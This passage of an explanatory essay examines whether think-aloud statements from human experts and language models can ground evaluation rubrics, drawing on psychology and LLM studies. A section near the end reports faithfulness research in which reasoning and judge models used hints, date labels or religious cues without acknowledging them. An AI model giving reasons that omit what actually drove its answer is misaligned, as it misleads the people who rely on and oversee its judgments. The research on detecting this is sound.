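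Those results come from software testing, where an observer can see someone click the wrong button even if she says nothing about it. An observer sees much less when someone reads a text, so a thought that the reader forgets before speaking is more likely to be lost. *Reading aloud and the delay of feedback*, a study of methods for evaluating public information, supports this. Its experiments tested whether readers find more problems because they read the text aloud or because they comment straight away. They suggested that timing was the key factor, since readers detected fewer problems when they commented later. For outputs that people read, this favours concurrent think-aloud, with retrospective questions to clarify particular remarks.

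### Other ways to collect reactions

The same study compared think-aloud with two other ways of collecting readers' reactions to a document. In the plus-minus method, readers put pluses and minuses beside passages they like or dislike, then give their reasons in an interview. The other, Focus, is a software tool for collecting readers' responses. Think-aloud produced better feedback on comprehension problems than either of them. This matters if tenants are among the judges, since they may not understand a legal term in a reply. The study doesn't show that think-aloud is also better at revealing what experts think of advice they understand.

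Having to comment on a text changes how people read it, even when they comment immediately. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Reading aloud and the delay of feedback* found that people looked back through a text more often when they had to comment on it, and that reading aloud slowed them down. An adviser who rereads a reply to find something to say may discover faults that a tenant reading it once would miss. Such faults can still matter, as a wrong deadline would, but the developer shouldn't assume that tenants would notice them.

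Sauro and Lewis compared think-aloud with silent sessions, using 153 videos of people attempting tasks on their own. Evaluators who watched the videos found 36–50% more problems when people were thinking aloud. Agreement between pairs of evaluators was also higher, at 41% compared with 34% for the silent sessions. A developer who collects only scores from silent judges would probably miss even more problems, since a score of 2 for a reply gives less information than a video of someone struggling with a website.

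Thinking aloud also takes more time and puts some people off. Successful tasks took about 20% longer when people thought aloud. In four online studies with 314 participants, half of those asked to think aloud dropped out, compared with 19% of those asked only to share their screens. Younger people were more likely to decline. Paid experts on a scheduled call may be less likely to drop out, but a panel of tenants recruited online could easily end up with too few young renters. Typed comments are easier to collect from large numbers of people and need little transcription, though as van den Broek notes, they demand more writing skill.

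### Using an AI moderator

A developer who wants many spoken sessions could have an AI system run them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Audio Moderator vs Human Moderator in Think-Aloud Usability Testing*. They interviewed nine usability experts, built a voice moderator and improved it over several rounds. In a randomised trial, 60 people thought aloud while using a note-taking application, with either the AI moderator or a human one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they did their tasks or in how they spoke, but participants rated the AI moderator lower for its social qualities.

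A trial of this size could have missed a moderate difference. If each group had 30 people, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The participants were also using software, not judging texts, so an adviser might still criticise a chatbot's reply either more or less freely with another AI system listening.

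In the strict part of a session, the moderator does little more than read out the instruction and say "keep talking", so this is a sensible part to automate first. Asking for reasons afterwards takes more judgment, because the moderator has to choose which remarks need explaining and ask about them without suggesting a criterion. A developer might leave those questions to a person, or restrict the AI moderator to repeating the judge's words and asking what she was thinking.

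## Whether spoken reasons are the reasons behind the judgment

Suppose the housing adviser gives a reply 2 out of 5 and explains that it stated a deadline without asking where the tenant lives. Her explanation could mislead the developer even if she is honest. Having to give a reason may have changed her score, which would be reactivity. Or she may have scored the reply as she would have anyway, but for a different reason, such as its brusque tone. A report's *veridicality* is how truly and completely it reflects the thinking that took place.

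Veridicality is harder to test than reactivity because nobody can look up what influenced the adviser's score. Researchers usually change one thing, see whether people's judgments change, and then ask them whether the change affected their judgment.

### How giving reasons can change a verdict

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether analysing reasons makes people's preferences worse. In the first of two studies, 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam that experts had also rated. According to an online summary, AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, the students tasted five jams, and one group was told to analyse why they felt as they did about each. The other group just tasted and rated, and their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55, according to a blog post, Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*. The students who analysed their reasons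 agreed less with the experts.

In the second study, 243 students read about courses they could take. One group wrote down reasons for and against each course, another rated every piece of information about every course, and a control group only read. The first two groups' choices matched the opinions of "experts", students who had already taken the courses, less well than the control group's did. The evidence against giving reasons is weaker here than in the jam study. According to AcaWiki, the reasons group's ratings of the courses didn't differ significantly from the control group's, although the reasons group was less likely to register for the highly rated courses.

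Wilson and Schooler suggest that the two tasks harmed judgments in different ways. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use. Evaluating many features one by one can make judgments more moderate, so people distinguish less between good and bad options. A moderator who takes the adviser through a list of qualities before asking for her score might therefore get many scores near the middle of the scale.

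Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* that people settle on poor criteria because they often can't say exactly why they like something, so they mention reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. For example, someone may like a Monet painting at first sight but, when asked why, find it easiest to say that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is a dull subject. She may then adopt the lower opinion that these reasons imply, at least for a while.

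In one experiment, 43 students looked at two art posters, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones. Then 22 of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other 21, the control group, wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then chose a poster to take home. In the control group, 20 students chose an art poster, compared with only 14 of those who had given reasons. When an experimenter phoned about three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the control group.

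This follow-up addresses a weakness in the jam study. Wilson and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily mistaken, since she is judging what she herself will eat. The drop in satisfaction suggests that giving reasons led some people to choose posters they liked less in the long run.

The adviser might similarly mention a reply's length or its missing deadline, which are easy to point to, and leave out a tone that made her trust it less. The checklist would then have no question about tone. Her scores could also shift towards the reasons she had just given. A developer who tested the checklist against those scores would find good agreement and not notice that both had moved away from the judgment she would have made in silence. It is safer to test a checklist against scores from judges who haven't just explained themselves.

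All these participants were students judging jams, courses or posters, and in the poster experiment they wrote their reasons instead of speaking. People who make such judgments professionally may be less affected. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. The knowledgeable people's reasons were more consistent with one another and with the attitudes they already held. This evidence gives a developer more reason to worry about tenants than about housing advisers, though advisers may be affected too.

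### Reasons that don't match the causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that when someone explains why she liked a story, she usually reports what would plausibly make a person like such a story, based on theories she shares with other people, rather than a memory of how she came to like it. Her answer will be right if the real influence was noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

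In one of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the whole scene. Others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without either. The students rated the scene's emotional impact, then looked at the two passages and said how each had affected that impact, or would have if it had been included.

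Removing either passage made no detectable difference, with average ratings less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who read the crib passage said it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passages predicted almost the same effects that the others reported. If these students had been helping to build a rubric for moving fiction, an analyst would probably have written a question about vivid physical detail.

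People's reports were much more accurate in one part of another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers made four judgments about her and said how each detail had influenced each judgment. Other people, who had seen only one-line descriptions of the details, guessed how each would influence the judgments.

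| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader likes her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Nisbett and Wilson attribute the high figure for intelligence to our culture's clear ideas about what should count as a sign of it. The readers could report accurately by applying those ideas, and so could people who had never seen the file. A housing adviser's training likewise gives her clear rules about what makes legal advice wrong, so her reports about legal accuracy may be more reliable than her reports about what makes a reply supportive.

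Critics soon reanalyzed the job-applicant data, objected to the original statistical tests, and concluded that the readers did have access to their own thinking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the 1977 review was selective and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also objects to the comparison with outsiders, because two people may give the same answer even if one is remembering and the other is guessing.

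Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. The experiments still show that people can be confidently wrong about what affected them, but they don't show how often this happens when an expert judges something in her own field.

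### Ericsson and Simon's reply

Ericsson and Simon objected instead that many of these reports were of the wrong kind. People had often given them after the event, when they could have forgotten what they were thinking. The questions also asked what had caused a response, and the cause may never have been among the person's thoughts. A student can report noticing the messy crib as she reads, but she can't observe how the scene would have affected her without it, so she has to infer that, as anyone else would.

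This reply defends people's reports of what they are thinking, but concedes much of the criticism of their explanations for their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson's argument is compatible with this defence, because they questioned people seconds or minutes after a response and didn't claim that people could never be accurate.

Ericsson and Simon answered the work on analysing reasons in a similar way. They accept that "why" questions can change people's thinking, as Ali and Peebles (2013) explain in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*. Plain think-aloud can also impair performance, even if its average effect on performance is near zero. Ali and Peebles asked 60 psychology students to interpret six line graphs. Those who thought aloud as they worked interpreted fewer graphs correctly than those who studied each graph in silence before describing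 it.

Rubric builders often collect the kind of report that Ericsson and Simon don't defend. Chu and colleagues' experts, for example, explained scores that other people had given. They had the summaries in front of them, so forgetting was less of a problem than in a retrospective session, but they were still asked about causes.

People can give reasons for a judgment without noticing that they never made it. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), researchers asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas. They then secretly switched the contents, had the shoppers sample their supposed choice again and asked them to explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. In the other cases, they explained a preference for the jam or tea they had rejected. Similarly, an expert who easily explains why a summary earned a 2 might have explained a 4 just as easily.

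A developer who gives the neutral instruction to think aloud gets both passing thoughts and explanations of judgments. The adviser's unprompted "where does she live?" is evidence that she was thinking about location. If she later says that she marked the reply down because of it, her explanation is a hypothesis about her score. Both remarks can lead to the same rubric question, but the explanation needs testing before anyone describes it as the reason for the score.

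### What happens when raters score essays

Barkaoui (2011), in *Think-aloud protocols in research on essay rating*, tested both reactivity and veridicality with people scoring essays. The 60 raters were 31 novices and 29 experienced teachers of English as a second language. Thirty-five scored every essay silently. The other 25 scored 12 essays silently and another 12 while thinking aloud. All the raters did this twice, at least two weeks apart, once giving each essay a single overall score and once giving separate scores for five qualities, including organisation and argumentation.

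For the raters who spoke, Barkaoui used a statistical model to estimate how severe each was in the two conditions. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83, so strict raters mostly stayed strict. But severity changed significantly in 10 of 50 combinations of rater and scale type, and we would expect only two or three by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Raters were also slightly less consistent when they spoke.

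Nine of the 25 raters said they hadn't been able to voice all their thoughts, and six of the nine were experienced. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that practised steps leave little to report, although the experienced raters may simply have been more aware of what they had left out. Some raters said the scale influenced what they reported and how much. Seven seem to have had an audience in mind, despite instructions to talk as if to themselves.

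Most of the raters found thinking aloud very tiring or difficult. Seven said it lowered their confidence in their ratings, and six said hearing their own voice made them second-guess themselves. Nineteen believed it hadn't affected their scores. Barkaoui also concluded that reading an essay aloud draws attention to small errors and makes it harder to grasp the whole. An adviser who reads replies aloud might therefore comment more on wording and less on whether the advice is coherent.

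The study has some weaknesses as a test of reactivity. The raters always did the silent essays first, and the two conditions used different essays, so practice, fatigue or the essays themselves could account for some of the changes. Its evidence about missing thoughts comes from interviews, which depend on raters knowing what they had failed to say.

Lumley's transcripts show more directly how raters get from an impression to a reason. His four experienced raters scored 24 texts in silence and another 24 while thinking aloud. He analysed only the second set in his article, so the article doesn't show whether speaking changed their scores. Of the 3,747 comments the raters made while scoring, 89% concerned features that the scale mentions, which at first sight suggests that they followed the scale closely.

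One rater had trouble with a text that was appropriate and quite well written but very short. The scale's wording pointed to a 4 out of 5, but she said that "it doesn't feel like it should be four". She thought the text had too few ideas, and the scale didn't cover the number of ideas, so she looked through the other categories for somewhere to take off a mark. She lowered the score for presentation because of a couple of spelling errors, which Lumley calls a feeble pretext.

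If the judge had written down only her final reason, the rubric developer would have learned that spelling matters. Because she spoke as she worked, the transcript also records her real difficulty with the text. *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols* describes a similar sequence, in which a rater settles on a score and then often justifies it by matching features of the essay to the rubric. Analysts should therefore pay particular attention to what judges say before settling on a score, including their hesitations.

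Lumley's raters also had to score how well each text held together, which readers often sense without being able to say why. They tended to look for conjunctions, perhaps because they could point to those. This resembles the Monet example, where the reason that was easiest to state replaced the one that mattered. A rubric based on such comments might ask whether an essay uses linking words, and a student could satisfy it by adding words like "moreover" without making the essay hold together any better.

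### Evidence that speech carries extra information

There is also evidence that what people say can help predict what they will choose. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used recordings of 72 people thinking aloud before each of 19 choices between two risky options. For each person, a language model wrote small computer programs meant to reproduce that person's choices, tested them and tried to improve on the best so far. In one condition the model received only the person's earlier choices, and in the other it also received the transcripts.

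Xie and colleagues scored the programs on ten choices that the language model hadn't seen, using a measure that rewards accurate prediction and penalises complexity. Programs based on the transcripts did better for 59.7% of the people, and the average improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.001). The best program had a different structure for 69.4% of people. Many programs that compared the two options directly were replaced by ones that first worked out an overall value for each option.

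This result is difficult to explain if people's remarks are only stories made up afterwards. The language model got information from the transcripts about how people chose that it hadn't got from their choices alone. But for about 40% of people, the transcripts brought no improvement. The changes in structure are also hard to interpret, because Xie and colleagues don't report how often the structure would change if they reran the search on the same choices.

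The participants chose between options with stated gains, losses and probabilities, and spoke before they chose. Someone working through such a choice may well say the numbers aloud. An adviser's feeling that a reply is patronising is harder to put into words, and a reason she gives after scoring the reply comes too late to have guided the score. The study therefore supports collecting remarks during the task more than it supports asking for explanations afterwards.

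### Checks on the judges' reports

The developer doesn't have to settle this debate before using the adviser's remarks. She can test them on her own judges and replies.

To find out whether speaking changes scores, the developer could ask eight advisers to score the same 20 replies. Four advisers score replies 1 to 10 in silence and 11 to 20 while thinking aloud, and the other four do the reverse. Half of each group starts with the silent replies. This design avoids the problem in Barkaoui's study, where the silent and spoken conditions also differed in order and in the essays scored. For each reply, the developer subtracts the average silent score from the average spoken one. If the 20 differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, their mean has a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

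A mean difference of zero doesn't rule out reactivity, since speaking may make some advisers harsher and others more lenient. The developer should also look at each adviser's scores separately and check whether the replies keep roughly the same ranking. People rarely give exactly the same scores twice, so she also needs to have each adviser score a few replies in silence on two occasions to learn how much change is normal.

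The developer can test whether the voiced criteria account for an adviser's judgments by trying to predict her scores from them. Suppose the adviser voices eight criteria in her session, then scores 40 new replies in silence. A colleague who hasn't seen those scores marks which criteria each reply meets, and the developer correlates the number met with the adviser's scores. Each criterion should count equally, because weights fitted to the same 40 scores would make the prediction look better than it is.

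The result means little without a comparison. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outside observer's guess. The developer can apply this standard by asking someone who hasn't heard the session to write eight criteria from the definition of helpfulness alone. Suppose the adviser's criteria give a correlation of 0.65. If the outsider's give 0.60, the session revealed little that was particular to the adviser, but if they give 0.25, it probably revealed something. With 40 replies these figures are rough, and a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

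Good prediction still doesn't prove that a criterion caused the scores. Replies that ask where the tenant lives may also be longer and more polite, and the adviser may be responding to that. The developer can separate these by altering replies on one criterion, much as Nisbett and Wilson removed passages from the novel. She takes ten replies that give the 30-day deadline and adds a sentence saying that the deadline depends on where the tenant lives. Because this also makes them longer, she prepares another version with a harmless sentence of the same length. Advisers score the replies in silence, and nobody sees two versions of the same reply. The results might look like this invented example:

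| Version of the reply | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.9 |
| With a harmless extra sentence | 3.1 |
| With a sentence about location | 3.7 |

The sentence about location raises the score by about 0.6 points here, after allowing for length. If the score had stayed at 3.1, location might not have been the real reason for the low scores, or another fault might have kept them down. The developer should therefore try the change on some better replies too. She can also change features that nobody mentioned, such as tone, to look for influences that the advisers couldn't or didn't report.

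### When a rubric doesn't describe its makers

A rubric question can be worth asking even if it had no effect on the adviser's score. A tenant who relies on the wrong deadline may lose her deposit whether the adviser marked the reply down for its legal content or for its tone. Housing law and the consequences for tenants justify the question about location, and the developer only used the session to find it.

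Some things that affect judgments don't belong in a rubric. In another study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. A complete account of their judgments would include position, but a rubric for stocking quality should leave it out. Similarly, an adviser may be harsher on a reply because she has just read an excellent one. A checklist that omits this effect is better for grading replies, even though it describes her scoring less accurately.

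How much it matters whether the advisers' spoken reasons are their real ones therefore depends on what the developer wants from the checklist. If she wants to reproduce their scores, a criterion that doesn't help predict them is of little use, however sensible it sounds. If she wants to set a standard for the chatbot, she can keep that criterion as long as she can defend it on other grounds. She should also look for good criteria that the advisers never mentioned. If softening a reply's tone raises their scores although none of them mentioned tone, and she thinks tenants would benefit from a kinder reply, she can add a question about tone.

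## Collecting statements from language models

The developer could also ask a language model for criteria that the advisers never mentioned. A model can write a page of statements in seconds, and nobody has to schedule a session or transcribe a recording. How useful the statements are depends on whether she asks for general advice on assessing replies, an imitation of an adviser, or the model's reasons for its own scores.

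### The prompt in InteractEval

Chu and colleagues collected statements from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave all four the same prompt, once for each dimension. The prompt asks the model to act as an assessor who rates, for example, the coherence of news summaries. It instructs the model to note what an assessor should keep in mind while it reads the definition of coherence and some samples. The considerations must apply to any summary, not just the samples.

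The prompt then provides the definition and four news articles, each with a summary and its score. It ends with a request for a numbered list of considerations in JSON, a format that software can read easily. The example list has five items followed by an ellipsis, so the number of considerations is up to the model.

If the developer adapted this prompt for the tenant chatbot, a model might return an item such as "Check that legal information fits the user's circumstances." The adviser's "Thirty days... well, where does she live?" refers to a particular sentence in one reply, but the model's item doesn't show which reply, if any, prompted it. The model could have written it from the definition of helpfulness alone.

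A verbal protocol also shows the order in which thoughts came. Lumley's transcripts were informative because they recorded a rater's doubts before she found a reason for her score. InteractEval's lists don't show this order. The prompt includes the words "while reading", but the model receives all four samples and their scores before it writes the first item.

The researchers compiled a similar list from the transcripts of the experts' remarks. An analyst who doesn't understand a statement on that list can check the transcript to see what the expert was talking about. The models wrote general statements directly, so there is no comparable record to check.

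Chu and colleagues concede that the models compose a response to the prompt from knowledge they gained in training rather than think aloud. The statements may still be good candidate criteria, but Ericsson and Simon's argument for trusting think-aloud statements depends on a theory of human short-term memory, so it doesn't support trusting a model's statements.

### Three kinds of model text

A developer could use "think-aloud" for three quite different texts from a model. These invented examples concern the reply about the tenant's deposit.

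| Kind of text | What the developer asks for | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| List of considerations | Points to keep in mind when assessing replies | "Legal information should fit the user's circumstances." |
| Simulated think-aloud | The thoughts of a housing adviser as she reads | "Hmm, thirty days... is that right where she lives?" |
| Reasoning before a verdict | A score for the reply, after working through it | "The reply states a deadline but not where it applies, so 3 out of 5." |

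A model's list of considerations is evidence of what it can say about assessing this kind of text. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so the list may well include criteria that experienced advisers would endorse. But people, and the model itself, might not pay attention to those criteria when reading a reply, so the developer should treat the list like one that a well-read colleague wrote without a reply in front of her.

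A simulated think-aloud is a prediction of what a person would say. A "hmm" in it is part of the imitation and doesn't show that the model hesitated. To use the simulation as evidence about advisers, the developer needs some real transcripts to compare it with. Without them, she can still take ideas from it, but she shouldn't report that advisers care about those ideas.

Reasoning text could show what influenced the model's own score. A model generates text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so reasoning written before a score can affect it, but an explanation written afterward cannot. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what actually influenced the answer, much like veridicality in people. Even if the reasoning were perfectly faithful, the developer would learn about the model's judgment, not the advisers'. That is useful if she plans to use the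 same model as a judge.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

Researchers test faithfulness much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people, but they usually check whether the model's text mentions the influence rather than asking the model about it afterwards.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write out their reasoning before answering, mention the hints they use. The researchers slipped hints into questions, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the researchers' summary of their results, reports that when the models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it an average of 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1.

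In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added six kinds of hint to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave the questions to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% of cases for the lowest-scoring model and 89.9% for the highest. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. These rates depend partly on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

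Young also searched for keywords that suggest a model had registered the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A developer who saves only the explanation in the final answer may therefore lose most of what the reasoning contained. Some companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, and the summary could also leave things out.

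Answering multiple-choice questions, which have right answers, is quite different from judging a chatbot's advice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on a closer task. Each model compared two texts, chose the better one and gave a short reason. The texts were 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative writing. The researchers added false labels, for example dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels.

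Some results for the date labels appear below. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the first text when the labels were swapped.

| Judge model | Texts | Shift towards the "2025" text | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Creative writing | 29 | 5% |
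| Claude 3 Haiku | Creative writing | 71 | 0% |

The last column counts all the reasons, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect, so a perfectly faithful model wouldn't score 100%. The models also wrote their reasons after the verdict and had to keep them short. Even so, a shift of 30 points means that swapping the labels changed GPT-4o's verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs, and none of its reasons mentioned the date. *The Silent Judge* (2025), which used similar labels, also found no mention of them in any of its conditions.

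Longer reasoning can also leave out a factor that affected the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) added one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation to loan applications that Claude Sonnet 4 decided on. When the added sentence changed the decision, the model's response cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

A model may be especially likely to leave an influence unmentioned when it has to infer that influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found that all 15 models it studied recorded a decision to follow someone's preference less often when the preference was implicit in material such as emails. Scored samples also convey a standard without stating it, so a model's reasoning may not mention how the samples affected its scores.

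These experiments all test for omissions, so they don't show that the reasons a model does give are false. If a model writes that it took off a point because the reply didn't specify where the deadline applies, that may be the real reason. The developer can check by altering the reply, as she did with the advisers. This is easier with a model, because an adviser would recognise a reply they had already read. A model can score both versions in separate conversations, as long as its memory features are off, and the developer can easily repeat the comparison many times.

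### How simulated think-aloud differs from human speech

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) made the most direct comparison of simulated and human speech. The study used recordings of ten students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems with tutoring software. The recordings contained 630 remarks, each tied to a step in a problem. At each step, GPT-4.1 played a novice student and wrote the next remark. In one condition it received only the student's previous remark. In the other, it also received the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

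The researchers measured how close in meaning each simulated remark was to the real one, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.16 with little context and 0.19 with more. These scores would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between two students' remarks at the same step, since students also differ. The differences in style are clearer. GPT-4.1's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed more smoothly from what the student had just said. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model produced a worked solution to the whole problem.

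GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model's average estimate of their chance of success was 69% with little context and 83% with more. It overestimated them by less when it answered yes or no instead of giving a probability. A smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed the same tendencies.

Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from polished expert solutions and have none of the memory limits that make people's speech fragmentary. They kept the prompts simple on purpose, so more detailed instructions might produce more realistic remarks. The gap between models and people may also be smaller for housing advisers than for chemistry novices, because experts speak more coherently. For the tenant chatbot, the findings are mainly a warning that simulated tenants may understand replies that would confuse real ones.

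*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) found the same problem in software testing. Ten people thought aloud while attempting tasks, five in a language-learning app and five in a travel-booking app. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the same tasks from screenshots, in 16 runs altogether, and gave reasons for each step. The researchers counted a potential failure point wherever someone's explanation showed confusion or uncertainty.

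| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Average failure points per person or run | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Together, the people found 10 failure points and the 16 model runs found 3. One task was to find a lesson about food and drink, which could have been in either of two menus. One participant said she didn't know which to choose. The model also wrote that both were possible, but it picked the more likely one without describing the choice as confusing. People also misremembered where they had seen things, whereas the models had a record of every earlier screen.

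The prompt may have contributed to this. Early versions of the prompt had led to aimless clicking, so the researchers told the models to list the possible actions and rate each one before choosing. These instructions probably made the models more methodical than people exploring a new app.

In a second experiment, the models rated how confusing each screen was as they went through the tasks. These ratings did predict where people had trouble. Across six runs, the odds that a person had found a screen confusing were between 2.2 and 7.5 times higher when the model rated it as confusing. The predictions were much weaker when the models saw each screen without the steps that led to it, and only two of those six runs gave a statistically significant result.

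A developer could apply this to her own prompts. She can give a model the whole conversation and ask which words or steps a tenant might not understand, instead of asking it to read a reply as a tenant would and hoping that it acts confused. She can then check its predictions with a few real tenants.

Other simulations have covered more of what people find. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier system, SimUser, which in 20 rounds of feedback identified 80% of the usability issues that people had found. In *Cognitive Echo*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2025) tried to make simulated students more realistic by training models on records of real students using a tutoring system. They report that the simulated students could describe their learning and apply their strategies to new tasks. A developer would still need to compare the simulated students' remarks with those of real students before relying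 on them.

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) is the study closest to collecting reasons for a judgment. It used 29 tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, a user-research platform. In these tests, 2,073 people chose between designs such as app screens or notifications and answered questions about their choices. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 then simulated the participants. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which helps companies run tests with real people, so they have some commercial interest in the result.

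GPT-4.1's most popular design matched people's most popular design in 53% of 78 tasks, and GPT-5.2's did in 65%. The improvement wasn't statistically significant, but 78 tasks are too few to rule out a real gain of that size. Each task offered only a few designs, so some of the matches would have happened by chance.

The models' explanations differed from people's even when the choices matched. The models praised generic qualities such as clarity, and sometimes singled out buttons that were identical in every design. They described a design as familiar "from other websites" without naming any. People talked about their feelings and about specific differences between the options. Some people disliked every option, which the simulated participants never did. The models also accepted wording that people found unfamiliar.

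These were reactions to pictures, so a simulation might do better with chatbot replies. But in all three studies, simulated people had less trouble than real ones, whether with chemistry, menus or wording. A rubric based on simulated tenants could therefore lack questions about whether a reply is easy to follow, even if its questions about legal accuracy are good.

GPT-5.2, the newest model in these comparisons, dates from 2025, so a developer with a later model can run a small comparison herself. She records three or four advisers thinking aloud as they read a set of replies, keeps their transcripts out of the prompt, and asks the model to simulate an adviser reading the same replies. An analyst who doesn't know which remarks came from the model then counts how many of the advisers' points the model also made and how many of the model's points no adviser made.

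### Several models or several samples

Chu and colleagues used four experts and four models to limit the influence of any one source's quirks. A simpler option is to ask one model several times. Models choose their words partly at random, so repeated requests produce different lists. A setting called *temperature* controls the amount of randomness.

Differences between a model's statements may be superficial. Kuric and colleagues ran their basic simulation three times and found no significant differences between the runs. Reducing the temperature or removing detailed descriptions of the participants also made little difference. How they asked for the answers mattered more. When GPT-4.1 simulated one participant at a time, it kept choosing the same few designs, and its distribution of choices differed significantly from the people's in 91% of tasks. When it wrote answers for 20 participants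 at once, this fell to 44%. A developer who wants varied statements might therefore ask for several advisers' views in a single response, though this could also produce disagreements that real advisers wouldn't have.

Results from Zhong and colleagues suggest that a second model adds more variety than a second run of the same model. They measured how well pairs of runs agreed about which screens were confusing, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When the models had the earlier steps, agreement averaged 0.62 between runs of the same model and 0.46 between runs of different models. Disagreement gives the developer more candidate criteria to test, though it may only mean that one of the models is worse.

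The models in InteractEval also had different strengths. When Chu and colleagues built checklists from one model's statements at a time, the checklists from Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed best with human scores for fluency, and those from GPT-4 agreed best for consistency and relevance. Averaged across the four dimensions, GPT-4's statements gave the highest correlation (0.64) and Llama 3.1 8B's gave the lowest (0.52). GPT-4 also turned all the statements into questions and answered them, which may have favoured its own statements. Combining all four models' statements gave better results than using a single model's did on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

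The developer can count how many new criteria each run or model adds, as she did with the advisers, but she should be careful about when to stop. If ten runs of one model produce the same eight criteria, she has learned only what that model tends to write for that prompt. The discovery formula assumes independent judges, but repeated runs share the same training and so the same blind spots.

### Judging first, with and without samples

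InteractEval's prompt includes the scores, so the model does not have to judge anything. The developer could instead ask the model to score each reply, quote the passage that most affected the score, and say what was good or bad about that passage. She would ask for general considerations only after the model had gone through all the replies. Each statement would then be linked to a particular passage, much like an adviser's remark, and the analyst could see what the model had generalised from.

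Asking for the score first also prevents the explanation from changing it, but the explanation may then just defend the score, as people's explanations can. If the model reasons first, it may score more carefully, and the score may actually result from that reasoning. The developer could try both orders on the same replies in separate conversations. If the scores differ a lot, explaining affects this model's judgments, and she should choose the order whose scores agree better with the advisers' silent scores.

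Sample outputs take up most of InteractEval's prompt, but it isn't clear how much they help. Chu and colleagues point out that checklists based on GPT-4's statements alone had a slightly higher average correlation with human scores (0.635) than CheckEval's checklists (0.620), which people and GPT-4 had built without samples. They credit the think-aloud prompt, but the two systems also chose their criteria and filtered their questions differently, so we can't tell from this small gap how much the samples contributed.

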